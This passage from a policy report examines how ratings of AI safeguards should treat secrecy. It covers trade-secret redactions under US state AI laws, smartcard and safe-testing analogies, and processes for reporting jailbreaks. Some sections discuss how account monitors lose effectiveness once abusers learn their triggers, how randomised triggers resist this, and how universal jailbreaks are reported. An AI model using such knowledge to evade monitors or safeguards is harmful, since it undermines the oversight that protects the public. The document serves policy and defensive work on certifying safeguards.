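| California, SB 53 | Its safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | What it finds "necessary to protect" trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws | Nobody automatically, but the developer must keep the removed material for five years |
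| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Its safety and security protocol | Trade secrets, private or legally confidential information, and details that would endanger public safety in ways it can "reasonably predict" | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division can ask for it |

The security and public-safety grounds for withholding information concern attackers. A developer could cite these grounds to withhold a classifier's weights, but hardly to withhold the fact that it has a classifier. The EU's wording is closest to what an evaluator considers when scoring the knowledge factor, because it depends on whether publication would make the safeguard less effective. The trade-secret ground concerns competitors, so it can cover details that no attacker could use.

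California also requires the developer to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. The two indices can lower a company's standing, but they carry no legal penalty for a false claim.

These laws conflict less with giving credit for secrecy than they might seem to. They require descriptions of safety measures and summaries of risk assessments, not source code, weights or exact thresholds. If a scheme scored AI safeguards as ENISA scores chips, a developer could usually comply with the laws without publishing the details an attacker needs, and so keep its points for secrecy.

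### How trade secrets could defeat the purpose

Hattingh (2025) argues in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that the exception for trade secrets can leave very little information in the documents developers publish. He examined bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois as they stood in September 2025. All four let a developer remove whatever it considered necessary to protect its trade secrets, even if the rest of the document no longer made sense. None set out a way for the state to contest a redaction.

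The legal definition of a trade secret is broad. It covers information that a company keeps secret and that has commercial value because it is secret. Hattingh says this could include a model's architecture, its training data, its system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model), or failed research. Even the fact that a company is working on a certain capability could qualify. Companies in other industries have claimed trade secrecy for fracking chemicals and cigarette ingredients.

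He expects two kinds of harmful redaction. Some redactions would be legitimate but would hide what readers most need to know. His example is a company that invents a very efficient way to test for dangerous capabilities, which a competitor could copy from the basic idea alone. The company could legally redact the whole procedure, but then nobody outside could judge whether the test was any good. Other redactions would have a weak legal basis. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only after a dispute, so a company could claim trade secrecy to hide something embarrassing, and the claim may never be challenged.

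The bills contained some checks, but Hattingh considers them weak. The bills required developers to describe and justify their redactions but set no standard for an adequate justification. Officials in every state except California could ask to see the unredacted text, but they had no duty to ask, and the bills didn't specify what they could do with it. Michigan and Illinois would have required annual audits, but Hattingh doubts that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to examine disputed claims of secrecy.

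He proposes two changes:

1. A developer could not withhold information as a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks, or about how the developer manages them. The developer could still withhold it on security or public-safety grounds.
2. The developer would send its redactions and the reasons for them to the state's attorney general. If the attorney general disagreed, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public, and would then publish the revised text.

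He considers the first change more important because it affects what states can do later. The US Constitution treats trade secrets as property, which the government can't take without compensation. Whether forced publication counts as taking depends largely on whether the company could reasonably expect secrecy when it invested. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the government could not publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but could publish data submitted after the promise had ended. In 2002 an appeals court blocked a state law on publishing cigarette ingredients, although nobody had promised the tobacco companies secrecy. The court reasoned that the companies could expect it because the law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret. If AI laws protect trade secrets without limit for ten years, developers could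 make the same argument.

California enacted SB 53 without either change, so this concern also applies to the final law.

### The case for the developers

Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping competitors from copying their work. Hattingh agrees that AI companies have extremely valuable secrets that the law has strong reasons to protect. If a company must publish a testing method that took two years to develop, its competitors get the method free, and the company has less reason to fund the next one.

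This argument is weaker for safety mechanisms than for other inventions. When a competitor copies a better training method, the inventor loses an advantage and the public gains little safety, whereas copying a better classifier or safety test makes both companies' customers safer. The public might still lose if companies stopped inventing safeguards, but companies have other reasons to keep improving them, such as avoiding lawsuits and reassuring business customers.

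A more practical objection is that the proposed rule applies to redactions but not to omissions. Hattingh argues that the burden would be light because developers would keep considerable freedom over what to put in their safety frameworks and how to word it. But a company that expected the attorney general to challenge its redactions could use that freedom to avoid the rule by writing a vaguer document with nothing to redact. California's law limits this by listing subjects the framework must address, though a company can still address a subject in as little as two sentences.

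Developers can also argue that regulators need the details and the public doesn't. The EU Code takes this approach, giving the AI Office the full text. Such controlled disclosure may be enough if the regulator has staff who can find weaknesses and the power to act on them. The state bills gave officials access without requiring them to use it, so they offer less reason to accept a heavily redacted public version.

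Hattingh's exception would probably force few disclosures that help attackers, because the security and public-safety grounds for redaction would remain. But a company that could no longer call a testing procedure a trade secret might instead claim that publishing it would help criminals, which an attorney general's office would find harder to assess. The second change would therefore have to cover every ground for redaction, not only trade secrecy.

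### The reasons companies give

Companies already explain why they withhold some information when they answer the transparency index. Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that the company was protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Under the state laws this would be a trade secret claim, and readers cannot tell from it which of the 27 facts would also help an attacker.

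Google said it did not disclose information for 30 indicators, and gave specific reasons for some of them. It argued that details about training data could help someone "poison" the data by planting harmful material where the company is likely to collect it. It withheld the amount of computing power it used because competitors, or people with bad intentions, could combine that figure with others to work out its methods. The poisoning argument is about security, but the computing power argument is mainly about competition, so an official reviewing it would have to decide whether the security concern was strong enough on its own to justify withholding the figure.

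A company can publish detailed results on a safeguard's performance without explaining how it works, as IBM does. Its report scores a model on seven kinds of harm, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. The scores range from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception. An attacker can learn from them which area is weakest, but not how to get past the safeguards.

Two of OpenAI's system cards, the reports it publishes about a model's risks and safeguards, show a company disclosing less over time. The card for GPT-4 explained how OpenAI enforced its usage rules:

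- Human reviewers worked alongside automated classifiers, some of which used machine learning and others fixed rules.
- Users who repeatedly broke the rules could receive a warning, a temporary suspension or a ban.
- Staff investigated unusual traffic to find new kinds of abuse.

Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in the later card for the o3 model. They quote only a statement that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may break the rules.

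The earlier description gave attackers little they could use. It did not say what score triggered a block or how many violations led to a ban, and most users would expect a company to suspend repeat offenders. Leaving it out probably did little for security, and the public lost a basic explanation of how account monitoring worked. OpenAI does publish regular reports on malicious uses it has disrupted, which the Future of Life Institute counts in its favour. These reports describe cases the company caught, so readers can't tell from them how many it missed.

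Readers usually have to trust such reasons unless an assessor has seen the full text, as METR did with Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk.

### Government tests with unpublished criteria

Governments can also withhold the rules they use to judge a model. On 4 August 2026 Axios reported that the White House would not publish its updated framework for voluntary tests of the most capable AI models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, relied on that report to criticise the decision. It said the government would not reveal which companies the framework covered, what criteria the evaluators used, which "trusted partners" could get early access to models, or the reasoning behind its results.

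The institute mainly argues that an evaluation exists to give people a second opinion on a company's safety claims. If the public doesn't know who the evaluators are or what they looked for, it has to trust the government as well as the company. People may suspect that the developer's political connections decided whether a model passed. The institute also asks whether a company would still be liable for harm if it made a false safety claim and the government approved the model anyway.

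The strongest defence of secrecy is that some details of the tests could help criminals carry out cyberattacks. The Cato Institute accepts this but says the government could withhold those details and publish the rest, including the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging it. This seems right for most criteria. An attacker would learn almost nothing from "The safeguards must hold for 40 hours against a team of experts", although a list of the prompts that defeated the safeguards could be dangerous.

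Hiding the questions from the company under test can make the result more reliable. But under the White House framework, according to the Cato Institute, the evaluated companies are apparently the only outsiders who know what the government is testing.

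## Five rules for counting secrecy in a rating, compared

A scheme that grades AI safety mechanisms can publish in advance how it will treat a secret design. At least five rules are possible, and they suit different developers and buyers.

Under full credit, evaluators add points for guarded design information, as they do for smartcards. The rule rewards developers for protecting their design documents and delaying publication. It also benefits buyers who will replace the product soon, because the score is close to the effort an attack takes today.

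Under a known-design rule, evaluators assume that the attacker has every design document. Secrecy therefore doesn't raise the rating, and a developer can improve it only by building a better mechanism. This helps buyers who will use the product for many years, and it helps developers that publish, because a rival can't get a higher rating than theirs by withholding its own design. But the rule doesn't reward publishing, and developers might spend less on protecting their documents even if that protection would slow attackers down.

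A scheme could also print two grades, one for an attacker who has the design and one for an attacker who doesn't. This helps buyers who understand the difference, but it rewards developers for raising whichever grade their customers look at. Smartcard evaluators already calculate a similar pair of totals when they use special test samples. ENISA expects the two totals to be close and asks for further analysis if they aren't. Buyers would see any wide gap between the printed grades, but thieves could use the same information to work out which designs are worth stealing.

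With capped credit, evaluators add points for secrecy up to a low limit and remove them if the design leaks, which gives developers a reason to hide leaks. Because the limit is low, ordinary confidentiality measures earn as many points as elaborate ones. The EU's scoring method for security boxes in effect has such a limit, normally 3 points.

The last option combines the known-design rule with a separate grade for outside scrutiny. The lowest grade could mean that only the paid laboratory had tested the mechanism, and the highest that several skilled outside teams had attacked it and the developer had fixed the flaws they found. Developers benefit if they attract such attacks and fix the flaws found, including developers that keep the design secret but invite outsiders to attack the product. The grade differs from the AI Assurance Levels, which depend on how much one auditor can see. It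 needs a test of the outsiders' skill, because otherwise a developer could earn a high grade with a thousand hours of casual attempts.

### Two chips under each rule

Suppose chip X has a published design and its easiest attack scores 24 points on the smartcard scale. Chip Y is weaker, and its easiest attack would score only 20 points if the attacker had the design. But Y's developer guards the design at the Critical+ level, which adds 9 points, and recovering it from the chip would add at least 9 too. Assume neither attack needs the bespoke equipment for which ENISA recommends a minimum grade.

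| Rule | Chip X | Chip Y | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 24, Enhanced-Basic | 29, Moderate | Y |
| Known design | 24, Enhanced-Basic | 20, Basic | X |
| Two grades (design known/unknown) | 24/24 | 20/29 | Depends on the figure the buyer uses |
| Capped credit, at most 3 points | 24, Enhanced-Basic | 23, Enhanced-Basic | X, by one point within the same grade |
| Known design with a scrutiny grade | 24, Enhanced-Basic, plus scrutiny | 20, Basic, plus scrutiny | X on resistance |

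Full credit ranks X and Y correctly if the attacker starts today with no inside help, and the known-design rule ranks them correctly if the attacker has Y's documents. Averaging Y's two scores would give 24.5, which is accurate for neither attacker. X looks like the safer purchase for a company that plans to use the chips for ten years and can't tell whether Y's design has leaked. A company that will replace them within a year could reasonably prefer Y.

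Y's lead under full credit depends on the estimate for reverse engineering. If recovering the design from the chip added only 4 points, Y would score 24 and tie with X. If it added 5, Y would score 25 and reach Moderate. A 3-point cap makes Y's score much less sensitive to this estimate, because Y scores 23 whether recovery adds 3 points or 30.

With a cap of 4 the chips would tie, and with a cap of 5 Y would rise two grades to Moderate. Rising two grades on this scale takes at least 5 points (from 20 to 25), so a cap of 4 or less can raise a product by one grade but never by more. Publishing Y's design would still lower its rating by one grade under the 3-point cap, compared with two grades under full credit and none under the known-design rule.

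### What safe testers know about the safe

The safe industry has had standardised burglary tests for nearly a century, and its testers work with access to the design, even though the trade values secrecy. Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, calls security by obscurity a central tenet of the business and mentions a manual on opening combination locks that advises readers to destroy it once they have learned its methods.

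Many American safes have ratings from UL, a company that writes safety standards and tests products. UL (2009) lists classes from TL-15, for resistance to tools, to TXTL-60X6, for resistance to torches, explosives and tools on the body as well as the door. The number after the hyphen is the working time in minutes. To earn a TL-30 rating, a safe must keep testers from opening the door or cutting a six-square-inch hole through the door or front for 30 minutes, and the clock stops whenever the tool leaves the safe. According to Safe and Vault Store, a dealer, the testers have the manufacturing blueprints and can take a safe apart beforehand to see how it works.

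A dealer's description is weak evidence of what a standard requires, but UL's rules for home security containers explicitly require testers who are familiar with the container's construction. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2019) reproduces the wording for three levels of attack, and this requirement applies to all of them. At the lowest level, one tester attacks the container for five minutes. At the two higher levels, two experienced testers attack it for ten. The levels also differ in tools and in the size of the hole that counts as a failure.

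The European method is closer to the smartcard one because it adds up points. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) adopts the 2012 edition of the European standard for safes and strongrooms, which has since been revised. A test goes like this:

1. The manufacturer supplies drawings that show the locks, the bolts, the relocking devices that jam the door when someone attacks it, and any areas with special protection.
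2. The testers study the drawings and a sample safe, and may try out attacks.
3. They choose the tools and the plan of attack that they think will give the lowest resistance value.
4. They calculate that value from the minutes each tool is in use and the points the standard assigns to the tool.

Suppose a tool scores 10 points per minute for the noise and smoke that might give a burglar away, plus a fixed 20 points for the difficulty of getting and using it, including the knowledge and experience it requires. If the testers make a hand-sized opening in six minutes, the resistance value is 80, which just meets the grade III minimum for partial access. The standard adds points for an attacker's skill, as the smartcard method does under expertise, but it adds none for the drawings that the testers read.

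It also requires a cover plate inside the door, so that a visitor who sees the safe open can't study the lock and bolts. The manufacturer must hide the mechanism from passers-by but can't hide it from the testers. An AI scheme could likewise require basic confidentiality for certification without awarding points for it.

These tests make safes look weaker than they are in use. *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), from ESSA, a European security industry association, says that laboratories usually break in several times faster than burglars because they practise regularly, study the drawings and have several tries. Blaze gives the example of a US government container rated at zero minutes against forced entry, which may take an hour or longer to open in the field. He adds that the ratings aren't strict lower limits either, since someone may invent a better tool after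 the test. The ratings are mainly useful for comparing safes, which requires every safe to face an equally well-informed tester.

American lock ratings come closer to the two-grade rule. A skilled person can sometimes open a combination lock by turning the dial and reading small signs of what is happening inside. Blaze says the most important variable is whether the attacker knows and has practised this technique. Group 1 locks should resist an expert for at least 20 hours, while Group 2 locks should resist non-experts. Buyers can see which kind of attacker the rating assumes, although most commercial safes have Group 2 or unrated locks.

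The safe trade offers some support for keeping designs private. Older German standards told manufacturers exactly how to build a safe instead of testing the result. ESSA notes that burglars knew the basic construction, and that someone who learned to open one product could open others in a similar way. But the problem was partly that every manufacturer built the same thing. If only one company uses a published design, burglars who learn to defeat it don't learn how to open everyone else's safes.

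### Publishing the architecture but not the thresholds

Most AI developers that publish anything will publish only part of a design, so a rating scheme needs a rule for the part that stays secret. Suppose the easiest attack on a hosted classifier takes less than a day to invent and would score 17 points on the smartcard scale if the attacker knew everything. The attack requires knowing both the architecture, which the developer publishes, and the thresholds, which it keeps at the Sensitive level, worth 4 points.

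Evaluators count only the most closely guarded document, so under full credit, publishing the architecture does not lower the score. But the thresholds may not earn all 4 points. If the attacker can estimate them by sending requests for a few days, this adds 1 point for time and the total is 18. The known-design rule gives 17, two grades give 17/18, and a 3-point cap gives 18. All these scores fall in the Basic band, so the choice of rule hardly matters.

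Now suppose the company closes accounts quickly, and estimating the thresholds takes over a month. This adds 4 points, so full credit gives 21 and raises the grade to Enhanced-Basic, while the cap gives 20 and leaves it at Basic. The extra points come from a limit on attempts, which would still work if the company announced it. If an evaluator using the known-design rule hands the thresholds to the tester, the rating will miss that benefit. The evaluator should give the tester the design but keep the normal limits on accounts.

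A scheme could treat thresholds as keys and leave them out of the known design only if each change of threshold stopped the attacks that had worked before. Most changes wouldn't, so thresholds usually belong in the known design.

### A safeguard in openly released weights

If a developer releases a model's weights and the only safeguard is refusal training, the attacker has everything the attack needs. All five rules therefore give the same resistance score, and the two grades under the two-grade rule are identical. Keeping the training data secret earns nothing under the full-credit rule unless the easiest attack requires that data.

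Comparing this model with one that runs on a company's servers is harder. If "known design" includes the weights, the tester can practise privately on a copy, and the hosted model loses the benefit of account limits. If it doesn't, the grade could become outdated if someone steals the weights. It seems better to treat the weights as a separate asset and print two scores for the hosted model, one assuming the weights are secure and one assuming they have been stolen. Only the second applies to the released model.

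The scrutiny grade could be misleading for a released model. Thousands of people might attack the model and publish what they find, which would count as extensive scrutiny, but the developer can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. A scrutiny grade should therefore depend on whether repairs reach users. No scheme should average it with resistance, because a safeguard that many people had broken could then get a respectable overall grade on the strength of that scrutiny.

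### A monitor with secret triggers

Some mechanisms stop working when attackers learn what triggers them. For example, an account monitor with 50 fixed triggers, such as particular phrases or patterns of requests, might catch 90% of abusers who don't know the list but only 5% of those who do. The full-credit rule would base the monitor's rating on the 90% figure, and the known-design rule would base it on the 5% figure. Capping the credit for secrecy at ten percentage points would give 15%. The two-grade rule would publish both 5% and 90%, so customers would learn that the monitor is useful but that its list must stay secret.

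The known-design rule works worst in this case, because a developer might remove a useful monitor that doesn't raise its rating. Rating the whole set of safeguards together and letting the developer use the monitor as an unrated extra would partly fix this.

Some expensive safes use a better remedy, which is to put their relocking devices in random places that differ from one safe to the next. Blaze thinks many relocking devices mainly stop novice burglars who don't know about them, since an expert can predict where they are in a mass-produced safe and avoid them. With random placement, even an expert who knows about it has to use a slower method of attack.

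The monitor's developer could do the same with its triggers. Suppose it has 1,000 possible triggers but only enough staff to follow up alerts from 50, so it picks 50 at random each week. An abuser whose work can't avoid matching 20 of the 1,000 has a nearly two in three chance of matching at least one active trigger that week, even if the abuser knows the method and the full list. Over two weeks, the chance is about 87%. Only the current selection is secret, and the developer replaces it every week, so the monitor would do well under the known-design rule too.

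ENISA already treats secrets of this kind more favourably than documents. When it scores test samples with known secret values, its strongest class is for values that employees can't leak because even the developer can't learn them, such as keys that a device generates internally.

### A leak after certification

If somebody posts chip Y's design online a year after certification, the five rules require different responses.

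| Rule | Chip Y before the leak | Chip Y after the leak | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 29, Moderate | 20, Basic | The certification body has to learn of the leak and reassess the chip |
| Known design | 20, Basic | 20, Basic | Nothing |
| Two grades | 20/29 | 20/20 | The body withdraws the higher figure, though buyers could already rely on the lower one |
| Capped credit | 23, Enhanced-Basic | 20, Basic | The body has to learn of the leak and remove 3 points |
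| Known design with a scrutiny grade | 20, Basic | 20, Basic | Nothing for resistance, though outsiders may now study the design |

A lapse clause works only if the certification body hears about the leak, but reporting it would cause Y's developer to lose one grade under the cap and two under full credit. The scheme could make the secrecy points expire on a set date, such as two years after certification, even if no one has reported a leak. Buyers would then know the longest time those points could be wrong.

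A leak may not make information fully public. Under ENISA's rule on sibling products, if anyone can buy the sibling but people don't know that it can replace a guarded test sample, evaluators still give 2 points for the effort of finding out. A certifier could do the same for an unnoticed design file on a public server until someone draws attention to it.

### How the EU scheme reviews a certificate

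The EU scheme has a procedure for flaws found after certification. The company that holds the certificate analyses the flaw and, where the method applies, calculates the attack potential. If the flaw probably affects the product's conformity with its certificate, the company has to send the certification body a report, including whether it can repair the product. If it can, it proposes a remedy, and the body reviews the certificate and may confirm it, withdraw it or issue a new one. If the company can't repair a flaw that breaks the certified claim, the body withdraws the certificate.

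Points for secrecy can determine whether a chip keeps its grade. Suppose a chip has a Moderate grade, which requires every attack to score at least 25. Researchers find an attack that scores 21, plus 4 because the attacker needs a Sensitive document, so the chip keeps its grade. If the document later leaks, the same attack scores 21 and the chip no longer qualifies. To notice this, the certification body would need to connect the leak with a flaw it had already examined and accepted.

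A leak on its own fits the procedure less well, because a stolen document isn't a flaw in the product. An AI scheme should therefore state that a leaked design is a reason for reassessment.

### How people report flaws in AI safeguards

A certification body for AI safeguards would depend heavily on outsiders to report flaws, but outsiders often have nowhere suitable to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run programmes that pay bounties for flaws involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher has to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the company's judgement of how serious the flaw is, under criteria the researcher can't see.

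Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either have no programme for reporting security flaws or exclude jailbreaks from it. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, and relies on feedback buttons and forms in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's argument, because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They also found no way to describe an attack method through those forms. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

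Both writers have an interest in better treatment for people who report flaws. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. But he says he has seen developers dispute the severity of findings and set their own timetables for repairs, even when he has good contacts there.

A non-disclosure agreement has a legitimate purpose until the developer has repaired the flaw. The agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe go further. Anthropic's covers even resolved flaws unless the company consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. For a certification scheme, this causes several problems:

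- The researcher may not be free to tell the certification body, so a grade can remain in place after the developer knows that it is wrong.
- A jailbreak that works on several companies' models may reach only the first company, because the agreements don't clearly allow the researcher to warn the others.
- Nobody outside can count the flaws or see how long repairs took, which a scrutiny grade would need to take into account.
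- Some skilled people refuse to sign, so the programme hears from fewer of them.

Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from acknowledging reports. Acknowledging a report creates a record that the company knew about the danger, which an injured person could later use in court. The developer of a certified safeguard would have another reason to avoid such a record, because the product could lose its grade as a result.

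Anthropic has a more open programme for cyberattacks. After the US government reportedly suspended access to the company's Claude Fable 5 model over an alleged jailbreak, Anthropic set up an unpaid channel that anyone can use without a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers agree the timing of publication with Anthropic and may tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company treats cyberattacks differently from weapons more because of outside pressure than because of the severity of the risk.

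Programmes can also be open to different degrees. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) describes four types, from public programmes to ones that only invited researchers know about. Some publish basic information but give the details only to successful applicants. Parsons, who works for a company that sells such programmes, quotes a suggestion from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that anyone could take part, while trusted testers get extra access. This would suit a scheme with two grades, because successful attacks by the public would be evidence about attackers who don't have the design, and successful attacks by trusted testers would be evidence about attackers who do.

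### What a certifier needs in order to re-rate

Suppose a certifier has found that a safeguard resists experts for 40 hours, and an outsider then discovers a text that lets anyone past it in ten minutes. To correct the grade promptly, the certifier needs the following:

1. A right to hear about the flaw. Every non-disclosure agreement for a certified product should let researchers report to the certifier, and the developer should have a fixed number of days to pass on reports and known leaks.
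2. A public standard for severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to be detailed enough for a specialist to judge whether a flaw qualifies, with an independent expert to hear appeals. Anthropic and several partners have published a framework for cyber jailbreaks that could be a starting point.
3. The original score for each attack path, including any points for secrecy. The certifier can then remove those points after a leak without repeating the whole evaluation.
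4. The exact version of the model and its safeguards that customers were using, since a text that defeats one version may fail on the next.
5. A way to warn buyers without revealing the flaw. The certifier could mark the grade as under review as soon as it has reproduced the attack, and release the details after the repair or at the end of a limited waiting period.
6. A new test after the repair, including reworded versions of the attack. Otherwise a developer could block one text and get its old grade back.

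An independent organisation could receive the reports on behalf of several certifiers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose one that would notify every affected developer at once and publish how often flaws occur, how serious they are and how long each repair takes. They point to CERT/CC, a US coordination centre that has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC, but the tool depends on developers being willing to respond. A certifier could require developers to respond if they want to keep their certificate.
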